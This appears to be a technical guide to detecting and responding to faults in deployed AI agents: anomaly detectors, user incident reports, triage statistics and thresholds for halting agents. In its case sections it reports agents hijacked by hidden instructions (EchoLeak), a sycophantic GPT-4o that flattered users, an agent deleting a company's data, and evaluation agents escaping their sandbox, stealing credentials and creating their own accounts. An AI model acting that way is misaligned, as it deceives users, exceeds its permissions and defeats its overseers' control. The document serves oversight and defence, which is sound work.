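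Outside testers can avoid some of these faults. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and kept one set of attacks secret from Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode against the attacks it had been shown. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen, but Anthropic's account gives no false positive rate for the stronger version.

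Another outside evaluation is less informative about the detector, because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with auto mode on, and none succeeded. With auto mode off, an average of 0.09% of the attempts succeeded.

A high number of blocks is also weak evidence that a detector works. At the payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic describes as a sign that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4% per call, about 10% of harmless sessions with 26 calls each would also include a block.

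### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the best-known case against learned anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why machine learning had succeeded in spam filters and product recommendations but was rare in working network security. Their explanation had five parts:

- Learning programs are better at recognising things that resemble their examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, while an anomaly detector sees mostly normal data.
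- Errors are expensive. A poor book recommendation costs little, but a false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.
- An anomaly score tells the analyst that something is unusual, but not whether it is an attack or what to do about it.
- Ordinary network traffic varies enormously, even within one network.
- Good test data are scarce, and attackers adapt to the detector.

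Sommer and Paxson's argument about variety applies least to an agent with a narrow task. The refund agent has four tools and usually calls them in the same order, so its normal behaviour is much easier to describe than the traffic of a university network. Sommer and Paxson also advised keeping a detector's scope narrow. The gap between a score and its meaning is smaller too, because an alert can name the unusual step. An employee can see what to look at from "refund without a policy check", but not from a reconstruction error of 0.5.

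Errors are still a problem when an agent has a narrow task, because a narrow task makes it easier to tell good runs from bad ones but does not make bad runs more common. TraceAegis did well on a clinic agent with a fixed workflow, which is close to the ideal case, but it would still raise about 330 alerts a day at the shop's volume and base rate. A fraudster can also keep contacting the refund agent to learn which claims succeed.

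Almost all of the objection applies to coding and research agents. Their tasks vary, their tools and models change every few months, and an unusual approach may be what the user wanted. An anomaly score can still help choose which runs a reviewer should read, but on present evidence it should not be enough on its own to stop an agent. For a narrow agent, an operator might use the score to hold payments for review once its false positive rate has stayed low on several thousand of that agent's own runs.

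### Which method for which fault

No single detector suits every fault, and researchers proposed combining learned baselines with known attack patterns as early as 1988, as Axelsson notes. The best starting point depends on the fault:

| Fault | Method to try first | Data needed | Speed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | Loop counter, with caps on steps and cost | Tool names, arguments, running totals | Immediate | Loops in which each call differs slightly, until they reach a cap |
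| Wrong tool order | Written order rules, or a sequence model for narrow tasks | Ordered tool calls and, for a model, many normal runs of the same agent | Milliseconds for rules and small models | The right order with the wrong content |
| Hijacked run | Limits on tools and data destinations, then a model reviewer | The user's request, tool calls, sources of the arguments | Milliseconds for rules, about a second or more for a reviewer | Harm done through permitted actions |
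| Plausible but wrong outcome | Comparison with an outside record, then a model reviewer | Order prices, current policy, the receiving system's log | Milliseconds for a comparison, seconds for a review | Facts that no record contains |
| Coordinated agents | Graph of messages and shared resources, read together with the text | Joined logs of all the agents | Usually minutes or hours, after the fact | Activity in another company's logs |

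A model reviewer can perform better with less data. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and all tool results before its action checks read a session, so that neither the agent nor an attacker can argue for approval. Including them made the checks perform worse on the real dangerous actions. Without them, however, the checks cannot see where each value in a tool call came from. If the user never gave an order number, for example, the checks cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A version that read only the tool calls missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

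All of these methods share the same limited review time. Five detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each could together flag nearly 5% of good runs, or almost 500 a day. The shop should start with exact rules, such as comparing each refund with the order price, because they raise few false alarms and can often block an action without human review. It can then divide the remaining review time among the other detectors according to how many harmful runs each one finds per hour of review, counting only those that no other detector has caught. A detector for coordinated agents may find nothing for months, but it is still worth reviewing one or two of its alerts a day because a single case could cost more than a year of wrong refunds.

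## Reports from users and outsiders

A detector can score only recorded data. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that $45 is on its way, the payment tool returns "paid", and the bank later rejects the transfer. The trace still looks complete. The customer may be the first to know that the refund failed, because she can check her account and see that the money isn't there. She doesn't need to know anything about agents to notice this.

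People find a large share of the faults in AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers and engineers together reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors found the rest. Users often identified cases where a service ran normally but its model gave a bad answer. The data come from one company, and the share reported by people may be lower today because the records are old and 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview.

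### Who notices what

| Reporter | What they can see | Example in the shop | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the result was what she asked for | The refund went to a card she has cancelled | Errors in her favour |
| Shop's staff | Similar complaints from several customers, or records that disagree | An accountant finds two payments for one order | Cases that never reach a person |
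| Third party | What the agent did to somebody outside the deal | A stranger receives a customer's address | Whose agent it was |
| Security researcher | A weakness that may not have harmed anyone yet | Small print in a photo changes the refund | How often anyone has exploited it |

Third parties, such as Hugging Face in July 2026 or a software maintainer who refuses an agent's code, can describe what an agent did to them but may not know who runs it. A stranger who receives a customer's address in an email from a shop's agent has no account with the shop and may not realise that an agent wrote the email. An agent's messages should therefore name its operator and give a contact for complaints.

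Researchers can find faults that no user would notice. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without any action by the user. A customer would have had nothing to report until somebody used the leaked data. Microsoft fixed the fault after researchers reported it.

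AI companies differ in how openly they invite reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Six frameworks explicitly described a reporting channel, eight explicitly described a bug bounty (payment for finding faults), and four explicitly described a way for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. The companies may do more than these documents describe. Bug bounties suit researchers better than they suit a stranger who receives a misdirected email and needs an ordinary contact form.

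People who have no way to report a problem to the company can submit it to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone. However, Ezell and colleagues point out that these collections lack the activity logs and system details needed to establish a cause. The collections are more useful for spotting similar failures across several companies' agents.

### What a usable report holds

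"Your robot lost my money" is a fair complaint, but it gives the shop nothing to search for. A usable version could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | R-77120 |
| Time | 3 March, about 2 pm |
| Expected result | $45 back on my card |
| Actual result | An email said the shop had paid, but nothing arrived in five days |
| Harm | $45 missing |
| Certainty | Amount known, time estimated |

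A customer won't know the run identifier, so the shop should put it in a "something went wrong" link in every email the agent sends. Similarly, OpenAI lets users include a conversation ID with their feedback so the company can find the matching log, according to Ezell and colleagues.

The certainty field follows Sidhu and colleagues' proposal that people filling in formal incident reports mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. They also want each report labelled as initial, follow-up or final, with a shared number that links the versions. This suits agents well, because the customer can report the missing $45 today and the shop can add the cause next week.

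The law gives companies little time to make their own reports. The EU AI Act allows 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 if somebody has died and 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company may not know the cause by then, so under the European Commission's draft form, companies give a likely cause at first and the definitive one in the final report.

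Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and work out what evidence would distinguish them. A cause can lie in the system (its training, standing instructions or harness), in the context (the task, the tools and what the agent read), or in what they call a cognitive error, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. Because some of the evidence is private, they separate what belongs in a report from what the developer or operator should keep for an investigator:

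| Evidence | In the report | Kept in case an investigator asks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted extracts that bear on the incident | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, with reasoning, times and anonymised session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings such as randomness | Records of changes to training and to the harness, and a secure way to rerun the system |
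| Tools | Names, versions and what each tool allows | Calls and responses, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

The tool's state is easy to overlook. If the shop's order record showed "refunded: $45" before the agent issued a second refund, the agent failed to notice it. If the record still showed "not refunded" because the first payment was slow to register, the payment tool is at fault. The trace of calls would look much the same in both cases.

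Users have some of the evidence, such as which accounts and permissions they gave the agent. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to share it voluntarily, as many software packages already do after a crash.

Reports also have to arrive before the operator deletes the log. At the time of the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. A customer who finds a wrong payment on her statement after 35 days would report it too late under the default. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the company can extend for an investigation, and longer storage where an agent makes purchases or does other risky work. In the shop, a customer's report should automatically stop that run's text from being deleted. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store no data, which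 may make a full investigation impossible.

### From a pile of reports to a list of faults

Triage turns the incoming reports into a list of faults in order of urgency:

1. **Link each report to its trace.** The run identifier does this exactly. Without one, the shop can search by order number, amount and time. If no trace matches, somebody may have used the agent's key from elsewhere, or the email may have come from an impostor.
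2. **Remove duplicates.** A customer who complains by email, by phone and on social media about one run has made one report.
3. **Group reports of the same fault.** Missing refunds from 12 customers may have one cause. Grouping by symptom, tool and version is a reasonable first attempt, which a reviewer can correct after reading a few of the traces.
4. **Rank the groups by severity.** One customer's address in another's inbox should come before 20 complaints about rude emails, because the shop can apologise for an email but cannot take back an address.
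5. **Watch the counts.** The shop can apply CUSUM to daily reports as it does to denied calls. A new "something went wrong" button will also raise the count, so it should note when it changes the form.

The difference between steps 2 and 3 affects the statistics. If 600 customers get refunds under an outdated policy, the shop has one fault and 600 affected orders, and should record both numbers. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem the lack of agreement on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. There is no standard severity scale for AI incidents either, so the same fault could be urgent at one company and routine at another.

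The Microsoft data suggest how much a well-filled report helps. Chen and colleagues compared incidents found by monitors and by people:

| Generative AI incidents | Found by monitors | Reported by people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all incidents | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| Passed on to another team | 9.3% | 14.3% |

Real faults caused 89% of the monitors' alerts and 93% of people's reports. But engineers took longer to resolve the faults that people reported. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the monitors' tickets, which name the failing service and often link to a troubleshooting guide. People probably also report harder faults, so better reporting forms would not remove the whole difference.

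### Complaints that cluster on one version

When several reports are similar, investigators can look for what the affected runs have in common. Drug regulators use a simple measure for this, the proportional reporting ratio. They receive reports of side effects but often don't know how many people took each drug, so they compare the share of one drug's reports that mention a symptom with the same share for other drugs.

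Suppose the shop runs several versions of its agent. It has received 200 reports on version B, of which 30 mention double refunds, and 1,000 reports on the other versions, of which 20 do:

PRR = (30 / 200) / (20 / 1,000) = 0.15 / 0.02 = 7.5

Double refunds make up 7.5 times as large a share of the complaints about version B. With these counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 13, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A small count can also produce a high ratio, such as 5 from a single mention in 10 reports. A common rule of thumb in drug safety requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a statistical test.

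The ratio is robust to some kinds of under-reporting. Few customers will complain about receiving a second refund, but this doesn't distort the ratio if they are equally reluctant on every version. If publicity doubled every kind of complaint about version B, the count would be 60 out of 400 and the ratio would still be 7.5.

The ratio can be misleading when many customers complain about an unrelated problem. If version B also becomes slow and 1,000 customers report that, the share of reports about double refunds falls to 30 of 1,200, or 2.5%. The ratio drops to 1.25 even though the agent issues double refunds just as often as before. The shop knows how many runs each version handled, so it should also calculate double-refund reports per run, which the complaints about slowness would not affect. An outsider who has only the complaints must rely on the ratio.

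Searching many combinations of symptom and version creates false leads. 20 symptoms and 10 versions give 200 ratios, and about 10 of them would pass a test at the 5% level by chance if the tests were independent. A high ratio is a reason to read the traces, which can show whether version B pays twice.

### What users noticed and tests missed

Two companies have published accounts of faults that users noticed in 2025. Both cases involved language models in general use, not only agents, but an agent built on a faulty model has the same faults.

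In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three bugs in the systems that run the model. From 5 August, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. From 25 August, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third, also from 25 August, could make the model skip the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers made the first bug affect more of them, up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

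Anthropic could not at first distinguish user complaints about Claude from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the evidence they needed to reproduce problems reported on social media.

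An average over all requests would have hidden the early damage. Suppose that 5% of answers are normally bad, and that the wrong servers handle 0.8% of requests and give bad answers 25% of the time. The overall rate then rises only to 5.16%. A test of 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and it would take around 74,000 requests for the rise to equal two standard errors. But the affected users got five times as many bad answers as usual, and they kept getting them because a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Other users saw nothing unusual, and the reports contradicted each other.

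Grouping the reports by model and platform might have separated the bugs sooner. For example, the strange characters never appeared on other companies' platforms, and the wrong routing almost never occurred on Google Cloud. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, that it had found the causes and deployed a mitigation for each.

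OpenAI reacted much faster to a fault in its own model, but it had discounted a warning before launch. An update to GPT-4o, which reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests before launch generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval.

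After the launch, OpenAI monitored feedback and other signals for two days. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many people to the problem.

In a newer case, involving an actual agent, Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026 that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. From 26 March, a bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April,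 a new instruction to write shorter messages reduced the quality of its code.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff had all missed the reasoning bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, had made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic says it could identify and fix the faults because people used the agent's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. It now plans to have more staff use the exact version that customers get.

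| Fault | Began | Company withdrew or fixed it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Strange characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude skips the most probable word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 10–18 |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
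| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code loses its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Shorter messages in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The GPT-4o update changed the behaviour of the whole service at once, while at first under 1% of requests went to the wrong servers. This probably explains much of the difference in detection speed. The figures come from the companies, and none of the accounts gives the number of complaints per day, so outsiders can't tell whether a test such as CUSUM would have detected the problems earlier.

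### Missing, late and misleading reports

Most people who get a bad result probably never report it. Writing a complaint takes effort, and Rao and colleagues list how to reduce the burden on users as an open question in monitoring. Microsoft's 38.3% is the share of known incidents that people found, so it doesn't measure how many bad results go unreported.

Complaint counts can rank faults in the wrong order because customers report some faults much more often than others. Suppose 60% of a shop's customers complain when its agent wrongly refuses a refund, but only 2% when it pays too much. In a month with 30 complaints about refusals and 3 about overpayments, there were about 50 wrongful refusals and 150 overpayments. The shop can estimate these rates by finding bad runs another way, such as from the payment company's records, and checking what share of them customers reported. It can also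 ask a random sample of customers whether they got what they expected, which reaches people who would not have complained on their own.

Users cannot see some harms, as with EchoLeak, and they enjoy others. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its launch rated it favorably. Such feedback measures whether users liked an answer, so an operator needs other evidence to tell whether the answer helped them.

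A user may also cause the fault on purpose. The fraudster who persuades the refund agent to pay him $450 will not report it. If he gets the agent to send him a stranger's refund, only the stranger has a reason to complain. In such cases the shop depends on detectors and third parties.

Other reports are false. A customer or a coordinated group can claim that refunds never arrived in order to get them twice. A competitor could send hundreds of invented complaints, hoping the shop will switch off its agent. The shop should therefore check reports against the trace and the payment company's log before counting them as confirmed, and look for signs of coordination such as identical wording or many new accounts. A surge of unverified complaints might justify immediate extra review, but a long shutdown should require at least a few confirmed cases.

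Distrusting a wave of similar, angry complaints can also do harm, because the complaints may be accurate. Users complained for weeks before Anthropic explained the Claude Code faults in April 2026. Some told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that the company's response had left them feeling "gaslit", and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. People who think nobody reads their reports have little reason to send another, so an operator should at least tell them what it found.

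### Estimating what everyone missed

Detectors and users find faults in different ways, so each can be used to check the other. If a customer reports a bad run that no detector flagged, a reviewer can search the trace for something a new rule could catch. If a detector flags a run that nobody has complained about, the company can ask the customer what happened.

The overlap between the two also gives an estimate of how many bad runs both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many in a second catch carry a mark. Suppose that in one month the shop's detectors find 40 bad runs, users report 30, and 12 runs are in both groups. The detectors have found 12 of the 30 that users reported, or 40%. If they find 40% of all bad runs, and they found 40, the total is

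N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the two sources found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different runs, so they missed about 42 of an estimated 100. Users reported 12 of the 40 runs that the detectors found, a reporting rate of 30%. Because the overlap is only 12 runs, the estimated total is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that a run's chance of being found by a detector has nothing to do with its chance of a user report. In practice, both tend to notice the same glaring faults. Suppose the month really had 200 bad runs, of which 40 were obvious and 160 subtle:

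| | Bad runs | Detectors find | Users report | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) | 10.8 |
| Subtle | 160 | 16 (10%) | 12 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The shop would see the same 40, 30 and 12 and estimate 100 bad runs, half the true number. It would think it had missed 42 bad runs, when it had actually missed 142. Estimating obvious and subtle faults separately would correct this in principle, but the expected overlap for subtle faults is only about one run. An overlap of one would give an estimate of 192 runs with subtle faults, and an overlap of two would give 96.

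The estimate leaves out faults that neither source can detect. For example, refunds under the outdated return policy could add thousands of bad runs a month to the true total without changing any of the three counts.

Two other errors push the estimate upwards. If the shop fails to link 3 of the 12 shared reports to their traces, the overlap appears to be 9 and the estimate rises to 133. And when a blocking check stops a bad refund, the customer never sees it and can't report it, which also makes the overlap too low. The shop should leave blocked runs out of the comparison. If it has linked the reports carefully, it can treat 100 as a cautious minimum for the kinds of fault that both sources can detect.

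### Confirmed reports as labels

Once a reviewer confirms a report, the shop can add the run to its set of known bad runs. It can also train a detector on some of these runs, as long as it sets others aside for testing.

Unreported runs are less reliable as examples of normal behaviour, because users don't report every fault. In the month above, the detectors found 40 bad runs, and users had reported 12 of them. Suppose the detectors also flagged 10 good runs, making 50 alerts. If the shop counted every unreported run as good, it would calculate a precision of 12 / 50 = 24% instead of the true 40 / 50 = 80%. A detector trained on those labels would learn to treat faults that customers don't complain about, such as overpayments, as normal. A reviewer should read each flagged but unreported run before the shop labels it as good.

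Training the agent's model on user feedback carries a further risk. The GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers. A refund agent trained on customer ratings could likewise learn to pay too much, and customers would complain less as the losses grew.

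## How fast detection must be to prevent harm

A customer may take days to report a bad run, and a reviewer may take hours to open an alert. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly the damage becomes permanent. A response prevents the harm if

logging + scoring + queueing + decision + containment < time to harm

Each term on the left is a delay:

- Logging lasts until the record of the action reaches the detector.
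- Scoring lasts until the detector has enough evidence to raise an alert.
- Queueing is the time the alert waits for a reviewer.
- Decision is the time the reviewer needs to judge the alert and, if necessary, to find someone with the authority to stop the agent.
- Containment lasts from that decision until the agent has lost its access.

Their sum is the response time. Each term can be tiny or very large:

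| Stage | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Under a second, if the harness sends each event at once | 12 hours, for an action at 2 pm and a log scan at 2 am |
| Scoring | 32 milliseconds for Advani's small network | 10 seconds for Mohammadi's language model, or 6 hours for a CUSUM on hourly counts |
| Queueing | None, if software acts on the alert | Up to 24 hours, if an employee reads alerts once a day |
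| Decision | None, if a fixed rule decides | 6 minutes in the refund shop, longer if nobody knows who may decide |
| Containment | Seconds, to remove a payment tool | Hours, if staff have to isolate the agent by hand |

The fastest process that includes a language model takes about three seconds: half a second to log the action, a second to review it, and about a second to remove the payment tool. If an employee has to approve the halt, handling the same alert can take a day. Replacing a ten-second detector with one that takes 32 milliseconds would then shorten that day by only ten seconds, so the shop should first reduce how long alerts wait for approval.

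The shop has four hours to cancel a payment, and its employee reads alerts for two hours a day. If she reads them from 9 to 11 in the morning, in order of arrival, she reaches only about one in five in time. The shop could instead split the two hours into eight quarter-hour sessions around the clock and share them among its staff. This takes no more working time and cuts the longest wait to about three hours, as long as the alerts don't cluster.

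Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk.

### Which actions can wait for a check

An agent reportedly deleted data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. A fixed rule or a reviewer that takes one second could have acted in that time, but a reviewer that takes ten seconds could not, nor could a person who first had to read an alert. The time available to prevent any loss may have been even shorter, because the whole deletion took nine seconds and the first data was probably lost earlier. Stopping an agent also does not cancel a request that another system has already accepted. If one command deletes a database, the only safe time to check it is before the agent sends it.

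Other actions leave more time:

| Action | When the damage becomes permanent | What can postpone that | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Within seconds, if there is no other copy | A separate backup, or a tool that hides files for a week before it erases them | Blocking check, unless there is an undo period |
| Sending money | When the bank collects the payment, after four hours in the shop | A hold before payment | Exact rule before payment, then review during the hold |
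| Sending a message | When the recipient reads it | A short delay before sending | Automatic review during the delay |
| Leaking a secret | When somebody copies it | Nothing for personal data, though the owner can revoke a leaked key | Blocking check on outgoing data |
| Creating accounts or permissions | When somebody uses the new access, possibly within minutes | Approval by a second person | Blocking check |
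| Gradually corrupting records | When the last correct copy expires, or someone acts on a wrong entry | Old versions and a log of every change | After-the-fact comparison |

An after-the-fact check is enough if the longest likely response time is shorter than the time to harm. If it isn't, the operator can hold the action before it takes effect:

hold ≥ response time − time to harm

With one review session a day, the shop would have to hold refunds for 24 − 4 = 20 hours. With eight sessions a day, it would need no hold. An undo period instead lengthens the time to harm. If the deletion tool hides files for seven days before erasing them, a response time of one day is acceptable. When the harm is immediate and the customer can't wait, the shop needs a blocking check.

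A message cannot be unsent once someone has read it, so its time to harm is close to zero. If the shop holds every email for one minute, an automated reviewer that takes ten seconds has time to compare the recipient with the order, and few customers would notice the delay. A minute is too short for an employee to review an email, so the shop should give her only the unusual ones to check and hold those for longer.

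Records that go wrong gradually leave the most time for detection, but the errors are among the hardest to detect. Say the refund agent marks 20 orders a day with the wrong reason for a refund, and the shop keeps daily backups for 30 days. Comparing those reasons with the customers' messages every night would find the errors weeks before the last clean backup is deleted. After 30 days, every remaining backup contains some of them. Restoring an old backup also discards a month of correct entries, so a log of the agent's changes is more useful because it lets the shop reverse only those changes.

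If the agent's credential can also erase the backups or empty the folder of hidden files, the agent can destroy both copies in one run, and the undo period no longer helps. The shop should give those permissions to a different account. An undo can also come too late to reverse the effects of a mistake. If the supplier-payments agent pays from a wrong record after ten minutes, correcting the record after an hour does not bring the payment back.

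Blocking checks delay good runs and stop some of them, so they are not the best choice for every call. Anthropic found that Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. At that rate, checking all four calls in each of 10,000 daily runs would wrongly block about 160 calls a day, while checking only the refund call would wrongly block at most 40. An order lookup can usually be checked afterwards, since nobody has lost anything yet, but sending what the agent found outside the shop should be checked first.

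Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) added faster checks after an incident of its own. In August 2026 it reported that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October, AISI tightened control of internet access, added monitoring of each evaluation while it runs, and reassessed how it designs evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The monitoring shortens the response time, and the limits on internet access reduce what an agent can do before anyone responds.

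### What each minute costs

When an agent repeats a mistake, the loss grows with the response time. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent on the shop's British site pay one wrong £40 refund every ten seconds, straight to the customer's account, with no way to cancel. The shop loses £4 a second:

| Response time | Wrong refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | £40 |
| 1 minute | 6 | £240 |
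| 30 minutes | 180 | £7,200 |
| 1 hour | 360 | £14,400 |
| 24 hours | 8,640 | £345,600 |

No response time in the table avoids the loss entirely. A rule that compares each refund with the order would, if the fault is one that the rule covers. For other faults, the shop could hold each payment for a fixed time:

loss = £4 × (response time − hold), or zero if the hold is longer

Both times are in seconds. With a 30-minute hold, a response that takes 30 minutes results in no loss, and one that takes an hour results in a loss of £7,200 instead of £14,400.

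A cap on total spending would do little to stop this fault. At 360 wrong refunds an hour, the agent pays out £14,400 an hour, which is less than the shop normally pays for about 417 refunds of £40 an hour. Any cap that allowed normal refunds would therefore allow the fault too. Caps work much better on an agent that rarely spends money, or when they are set per card or per customer, because the normal amount is small.

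### When software should halt an agent

To respond within seconds, software has to halt the agent before a person has looked at the alert. It will sometimes halt a good run, so the operator has to decide how much suspicion is enough. The decision depends on three quantities:

- p is the probability that the run is bad, given everything the monitor knows.
- C is the cost of stopping a good run.
- L is the loss from letting a bad run continue.

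Halting costs (1 − p) × C on average, because it does damage only if the run was good. Letting the run continue costs p × L on average. Halting is therefore cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

With C = £50 and L = £950, the threshold is 50 / (50 + 950) = 5%. At a probability of 10%, the expected cost is £45 for halting and £95 for continuing. At 2%, it is £49 for halting and £19 for continuing.

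In this example, one missed bad run costs as much as 19 unnecessary halts, so the shop should halt some runs that are far more likely to be good than bad. At the threshold, 19 out of 20 halted runs would have been fine.

The shop has to work out the probability p from past runs, because a detector score of 85 out of 100 does not mean an 85% chance that the run is bad. In the earlier example of a review budget, about 86 alerts a day score between 70 and 85, and one of them is real, so p is about 1.2%. Another 14.5 score between 85 and 95, and 1.5 of those are real, so p is about 10%. With a threshold of 5%, the software should halt runs that score above 85 and leave those between 70 and 85 for a reviewer. If the shop used the average p for all alerts above 70, which is about 4%, it would halt none of them.

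L should include only the loss that halting can still prevent. If the money has already reached the fraudster and the run is over, halting gains nothing, however certain the monitor is. If an employee will look at the alert anyway, L is the loss that builds up until she does. For the fault that costs £4 a second, she might take one minute or thirty:

| Wait for a person | L | Threshold with C = £50 |
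|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | £240 | 17% |
| 30 minutes | £7,200 | 0.7% |

An operator with slow reviewers should therefore let software halt agents on weaker evidence. C also rises, because a wrongly halted run waits for the same reviewers, but making one customer wait usually does much less harm than letting an agent keep issuing wrong refunds.

C also depends on how much work the software stops. Pausing one run affects one customer, while removing the payment tool from the whole agent holds up about 208 good runs in half an hour. If each delay costs the shop £2, C is about £420, and the threshold for a fault that would cost £7,200 rises to 5.5%. The shop can lower C by preparing a fallback. AWS recommends a "circuit breaker", which detects that an agent is unavailable and sends the work that depends on it along another path. The shop could send refund requests to a staff inbox. If that cut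 the cost of a wrongful halt from £50 to £10, the 5% threshold would fall to about 1%.

If the possible loss is very large, the rule would halt every run. Suppose 5 runs in 10,000 are harmful. Each run then has a 0.05% probability of being harmful before the detector has any data on it. With C = £50, that probability alone exceeds the threshold once L is more than about £100,000. The fault in that case is in the agent's permissions, and an agent that can lose £100,000 in a run needs a payment limit or an approval step before it starts.

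The formula also assumes that halting an agent does no harm beyond the lost work. Stopping halfway can leave records inconsistent. For example, if the agent has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, the next run may pay it again. The harness should finish or reverse such linked steps before stopping the agent, unless the monitor flagged one of those steps.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

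After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published time limits for responding to concerning activity. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging the activity. The most serious alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff who can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine that the alarm is false within 30 minutes of being paged, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

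The rule in effect sets p very low, because doubt alone is enough for a pause. That suits OpenAI's research work, where C is usually a delayed experiment and L may be a break-in at another company. In the shop, the same rule would often hold up customers needlessly, because most alerts there are false.

If the notice and the decision each take their full 30 minutes, an hour passes between the monitor's alert and the pause. A page should normally arrive much sooner, but both limits are goals for staff rather than automatic cutoffs. In August, OpenAI was still building the software to terminate an evaluation when nobody answers the page. It was also developing tools to halt every evaluation of a certain type at once, so responders would not have to find each agent separately.

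Parts of the attack took less than an hour. On 26 June, agents obtained an administrator's token for Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. They used it to create one account of their own 13 minutes later and another after 22 minutes. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially made file to Hugging Face at 04:35. Three minutes later a Hugging Face server returned its own secret settings, and by 05:04 agents had shared the stolen credentials on their message board. An alert triggered by the upload would have left three minutes to prevent the leak.

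But agents had already got out to the public internet on 8 July, more than three days before the upload, which they were not supposed to be able to do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. With that warning, a one-hour response would have been fast enough. The estimate is OpenAI's own and looks back at a known attack, but it is sound to reason that when the harmful step takes minutes, a response that involves people has to start from an earlier step.

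### The practices of October 2026

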